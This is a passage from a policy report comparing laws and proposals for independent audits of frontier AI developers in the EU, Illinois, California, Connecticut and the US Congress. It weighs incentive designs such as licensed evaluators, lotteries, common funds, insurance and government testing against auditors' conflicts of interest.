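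| White House accord (voluntary) | Company, apparently | Company, apparently | Nobody | Unclear | Nothing enforceable |

An IVO, or independent verification organization, is a private body that a government licenses or approves to assess AI developers.

### What the laws and proposals require

#### Europe's Code of Practice

A developer that signs the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for serious risks, in addition to its own tests. It can skip outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as an earlier one whose risks are well understood, or if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

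The exception for failed searches could matter a lot, because few organisations can do this work. A developer that offers only a week of access and insists on strict control over publication may get no qualified applicants, and can then truthfully report that it searched and found no one qualified. The AI Office could discourage this by asking to see the terms the developer offered.

#### Illinois

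Illinois is the only US state that requires an independent audit of frontier developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York require large developers to describe how they use third parties, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls "a self-described policy commitment".

Under SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year from January 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor access to the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published, but may require the auditor to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

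The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the section of the law that contains the developer's main publication duties. That section also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor should in principle check whether the developer's public claims are true. The auditor could do this thoroughly or barely at all, because the law requires a finding on whether the developer "substantially complied" but doesn't require the auditor to run its own tests.

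The developer receives the full report and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the same redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General, and neither has a right to the full text. Suppose the auditor found that a safeguard had failed, and the developer removed the passage on cybersecurity grounds. Officials would see that something was missing and read the developer's reason, but they couldn't check it.

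The law fines developers up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. It has no specific penalty for an auditor that signs a false report, although general fraud laws might apply. A New York State Senate bill would add a similar yearly check of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks.

#### California and Connecticut

California will regulate auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire any. Governor Newsom signed a rewritten version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026, although AI Frontiers had written that the bill failed. A companion bill, AB 1405, became law the same day.

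An early draft of SB 813, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model hurt someone, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification and to prefer a lenient certifier.

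The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), drops the presumption, so an audit is relevant in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating IVOs. A designated IVO may charge market rates to the developer it assesses. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on funding changes that affect its independence, but not on its findings about any particular company.

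AB 1405 covers audits of the internal controls companies need to comply with state law on AI. From January 2029, auditors must register before selling these audits. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), forbids auditors from checking their own work or assigning staff who recently held a relevant job at the client. It also bars staff from negotiating for a job with the client during an audit. It dropped an earlier ban on taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the client within a year still has a reason to please it.

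California's AB 1405 bars any business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence. Illinois's law refers only to a "financial interest" and doesn't define it. Accenture will assess Anthropic's safeguards while also promoting Anthropic's products. If Accenture's work counted as an audit under both laws, the partnership would be more likely to break California's rule than Illinois's.

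AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to list any gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, but the report goes only to the client. The auditor must keep its supporting evidence for ten years, which could help a later investigation.

Under a Connecticut pilot, the consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and a policy institute then evaluates the results (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). AI Frontiers reports that certification would help companies in court without shielding them entirely. Other states would learn most from the pilot if the institute repeated some of the IVOs' tests, because the number of participating companies won't show whether the certificates are accurate.

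#### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed plan is a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The bill would require yearly audits on much the same terms as in Illinois. They would cover developers with revenues above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The auditor would check whether the developer follows its own framework. Developers with revenues above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI would also have to hire an IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit but should fail the IVO's assessment.

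Two competent IVOs could still disagree about what is adequate. Under the bill, risk reduction is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would have to put a value on benefits such as faster drug discovery, as well as estimate risks such as the chance of a biological attack. A developer could then shop for an IVO that values the benefits highly, even if every IVO agreed on the test results.

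A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. An earlier draft gave this job to the director of CAISI (since renamed CAISSI), according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, so the developer could not delay or soften a finding before officials saw it. Neither state's law prevents this. The report would also have to describe any material limits on the IVO's access. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

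The bill is less consistent about the yearly audit. Under one clause, the Under Secretary receives a redacted report, but another requires developers to supply an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. Read together, the clauses would give the Under Secretary the full report and state officials only the redacted version.

As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing their own requirements for catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. California bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. The bill's ban would cover only statements in a model's transparency report, and only if the developer knew they were inaccurate. Developers' disclosures outside those reports could therefore become less accurate even as third-party checking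 increased.

Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for developers whose AI largely builds its own successors (recursive self-improvement). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. If the bill does not pass before January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

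#### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord has no legal force. OpenAI linked its agreements with METR and three other evaluators to the accord, so the accord may have encouraged some outside assessment. But a company that hired a much friendlier auditor could also claim to have kept its promise.

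### The case for licensed private evaluators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, calls her version of this approach "regulatory markets". Under her proposal, the government decides what level of safety it wants, licenses private regulators that can deliver it, and makes developers buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, proposes a similar system of "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. AI Frontiers reports that the nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's proposal into model legislation. Fathom was also the source of SB 813, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2026).

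Supporters of private evaluators argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that rules go out of date quickly. If a statute named a particular hacking test, developers might train their models to pass it within a year, and the legislature might take another year to choose a replacement. A private evaluator could change the test within days. Competing evaluators also have a reason to develop cheaper and more accurate methods.

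Fathom argues that the FRONTIER Act combines this flexibility with public control. The government would set one standard and license competing verifiers to apply it, and could revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". Fathom promotes such laws, but the bill does contain the mechanism it describes.

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them, so evaluators might compete by being lenient. The Gujarat pollution audits support this worry, although the evidence from credit ratings is more disputed.

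A ban on fees that depend on results only partly answers the objection. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million per audit whatever it finds, but a favourable report raises its chance of being hired again from 50 to 90 percent. The favourable report is worth an extra $2 million in expected fees. This incentive exists even if the developer never mentions it, and the contract still complies with Illinois law.

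The threat of losing a licence could outweigh that $2 million, but only if the government would carry it out. If three IVOs served all the largest developers, revoking one licence might leave a developer with no licensed assessor for months. The FRONTIER Act partly accounts for the shortage by starting the duty to hire an IVO a year after the government licenses the first one with capacity to take on the work.

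### How to reward a private regulator for vigilance

Governments could also pay private regulators directly for doing their job well. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, used evolutionary game theory to study which payments would work. In such a model, players copy others who are doing better rather than calculating the best strategy in advance, so successful strategies spread.

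The players are AI companies in a race and the private regulators that check them. A company that neglects safety can move faster but loses out if caught. A regulator can pay for high-quality checks or save money with poor ones that miss more. The government chooses how to reward regulators.

A "bounty" incentive pays the regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour. Bova and colleagues warn that this can fail badly, because companies learn to adjust their behaviour to the regulator's effort. When the regulator is thorough, companies take care, so the regulator finds nothing and earns nothing. Their alternative, a "vigilant" incentive, pays the regulator unless the government discovers that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

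A simplified example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a thorough check costs $1 million more than a superficial one and catches 80 percent of unsafe companies instead of 20 percent. The government's payment is $5 million, and companies behave safely only when they expect a thorough check. The table gives the regulator's average earnings per company after subtracting the extra cost.

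| | Thorough regulator | Superficial regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty: paid only for a catch | −$1 million | $1 million |
| Vigilant: paid unless the government finds a miss | $4 million | $1 million |

Under the bounty, the superficial regulator does better because companies are careless around it and it occasionally catches one. Other regulators copy it, and companies become less safe. Under the vigilant incentive, the thorough regulator earns far more, so other regulators copy it instead.

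Bounties can still work if companies can't tell how carefully a regulator will look. If a share *u* of companies are unsafe whichever regulator they get, the thorough regulator earns 4*u* − 1 and the superficial one earns *u*, both in millions of dollars. The thorough regulator therefore earns more when over a third of companies are unsafe. But once the bounty has reduced the unsafe share below a third, regulators have a reason to cut their effort again. Frontier developers work closely with their evaluators and would probably know how thorough they are, so bounties are a poor fit.

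The vigilant incentive depends on the government finding the regulator's mistakes, and the table assumes that it finds all of them. If it finds only a fraction *d*, the superficial regulator earns $5 million × (1 − 0.8*d*), which is less than $4 million only if *d* is above 25 percent. A government that found one mistake in ten would therefore reward superficial checks. For the worst AI risks, most mistakes may never come to light on their own, so the government would have to repeat some tests or plant faults for regulators to find.

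Planted faults would also keep regulators from gradually ceasing to look for problems when their reports seem most reassuring. Without planted faults, if every company became safe whatever the regulator did, a superficial check would miss nothing and earn the full $5 million, while a thorough one would earn $4 million.

The FRONTIER Act's rule on revoking licences works somewhat like a vigilant incentive. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure happened because the developer ignored the advice. This gives the IVO a good reason to record weaknesses in writing. But losing a licence is a much cruder penalty than losing a fee, so officials may hesitate to impose it for anything short of a disaster.

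### Alternatives to letting developers choose

#### Assigning evaluators by lot

If a regulator assigned evaluators at random, as researchers did in Gujarat, a developer could no longer hire the most lenient one. An evaluator's chance of future work would also not depend on whether the developer liked its last report.

A lottery works best when any qualified evaluator can do the job, but AI evaluators are scarce and specialised. Suppose a regulator has licensed five evaluators, and only two can test well for biological risks. A draw from all five would pick one of those two only 40 percent of the time. If the regulator drew only from the two specialists, the developer would know it was getting one of them and could offer both other work beforehand. A rule against evaluators doing other work for developers would prevent this, but might make some evaluators leave the pool.

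Random assignment also removes the reward for quality that Hadfield, Ball and Fathom want, since a careless evaluator gets as many assignments as an excellent one. The regulator could restore that reward by raising an evaluator's odds of selection when repeat tests confirm its results. Evaluators would then compete to satisfy the regulator instead of the developer.

#### Paying from a common fund

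Under a common fund of the kind Koivula and Tlaie propose, an evaluator would no longer rely on any one developer for its income. States could raise the money the way Illinois will cover the cost of administering SB 315, by charging large frontier developers a proportional share.

However, if the fund paid whichever evaluator the developer picked, evaluators would still depend on developers for work. The fund would have to choose the evaluators itself, and its managers could then favour familiar organisations or avoid awkward ones. Developers should have little influence over the managers, and developers' contributions should be compulsory so that they can't threaten to stop paying after a bad report.

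Outside funding doesn't guarantee access either, as METR found with OpenAI. A fund would need a law giving its evaluators access to records and staff. The fund might also pay for superficial work unless somebody checked the results.

#### Requiring insurance

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance for developers. Developers would still choose and pay their insurers, but an insurer that underestimated a model's risk would have to pay the claims if the model caused harm. Insurers would therefore have a reason to look for accurate information, whereas a certifier may profit from being wrong in the client's favour.

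A cap on payouts gives insurers little reason to study the losses that worry AI regulators most. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 million in damage and a 0.1 percent chance of causing $100 billion. The expected loss is $101 million a year, almost all from the catastrophe. If the policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer expects to pay only $2 million a year. A safeguard that halved the chance of the catastrophe would prevent $50 million a year in expected damage but save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer might offer the developer little discount.

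A higher limit would help, but no insurer could cover unlimited losses, and an insurer's owners can lose no more than the company is worth. Insurers would also need past claims to set prices, and there are none for AI catastrophes. They would probably hire the same few technical evaluators as everyone else.

A developer might tell its insurer more than it tells regulators, because it could lose its cover for giving a false answer. The insurer would normally keep that information private, but a law could require insurers to give regulators their risk assessments. Regulators could learn something even from the price if one developer paid five times as much as another for the same cover.

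#### Testing by governments

A government laboratory doesn't need developers as customers, and it can send its full results straight to the officials who must act on them. Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so when a developer's information is insufficient. Government testing would also help where private evaluators operate, because the government could use its own tests to find the private evaluators' mistakes.

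Governments compete with developers for the same scarce experts and usually pay less. A laboratory as small as CAISSI could check a sample of private reports but probably couldn't assess every important model in depth.

Government testing also replaces commercial pressure with political pressure. The quick dismissal of CAISI's director shows how much control an administration has over its own testing laboratory. An administration that has promised economic growth from AI may not want its laboratory to find that a leading American model is too dangerous to release.

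Licensing private evaluators doesn't avoid this problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, who could refuse or revoke an IVO's licence. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on these decisions, and Congress's auditors would report each year on the IVOs' independence from the AI industry, but not necessarily on their independence from the government. An official could pressure a critical IVO by questioning whether its methods were obsolete, which is one of the grounds for revocation.

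Political control of evaluators would be less dangerous if several governments could test the same model or require their own audits. An American president can replace the head of CAISSI but has no such power over the British institute, the EU AI Office or an auditor reporting under Illinois law. The original FRONTIER Act would have removed the states' role in auditing, while Trahan's reported redraft would leave stricter state laws in force.
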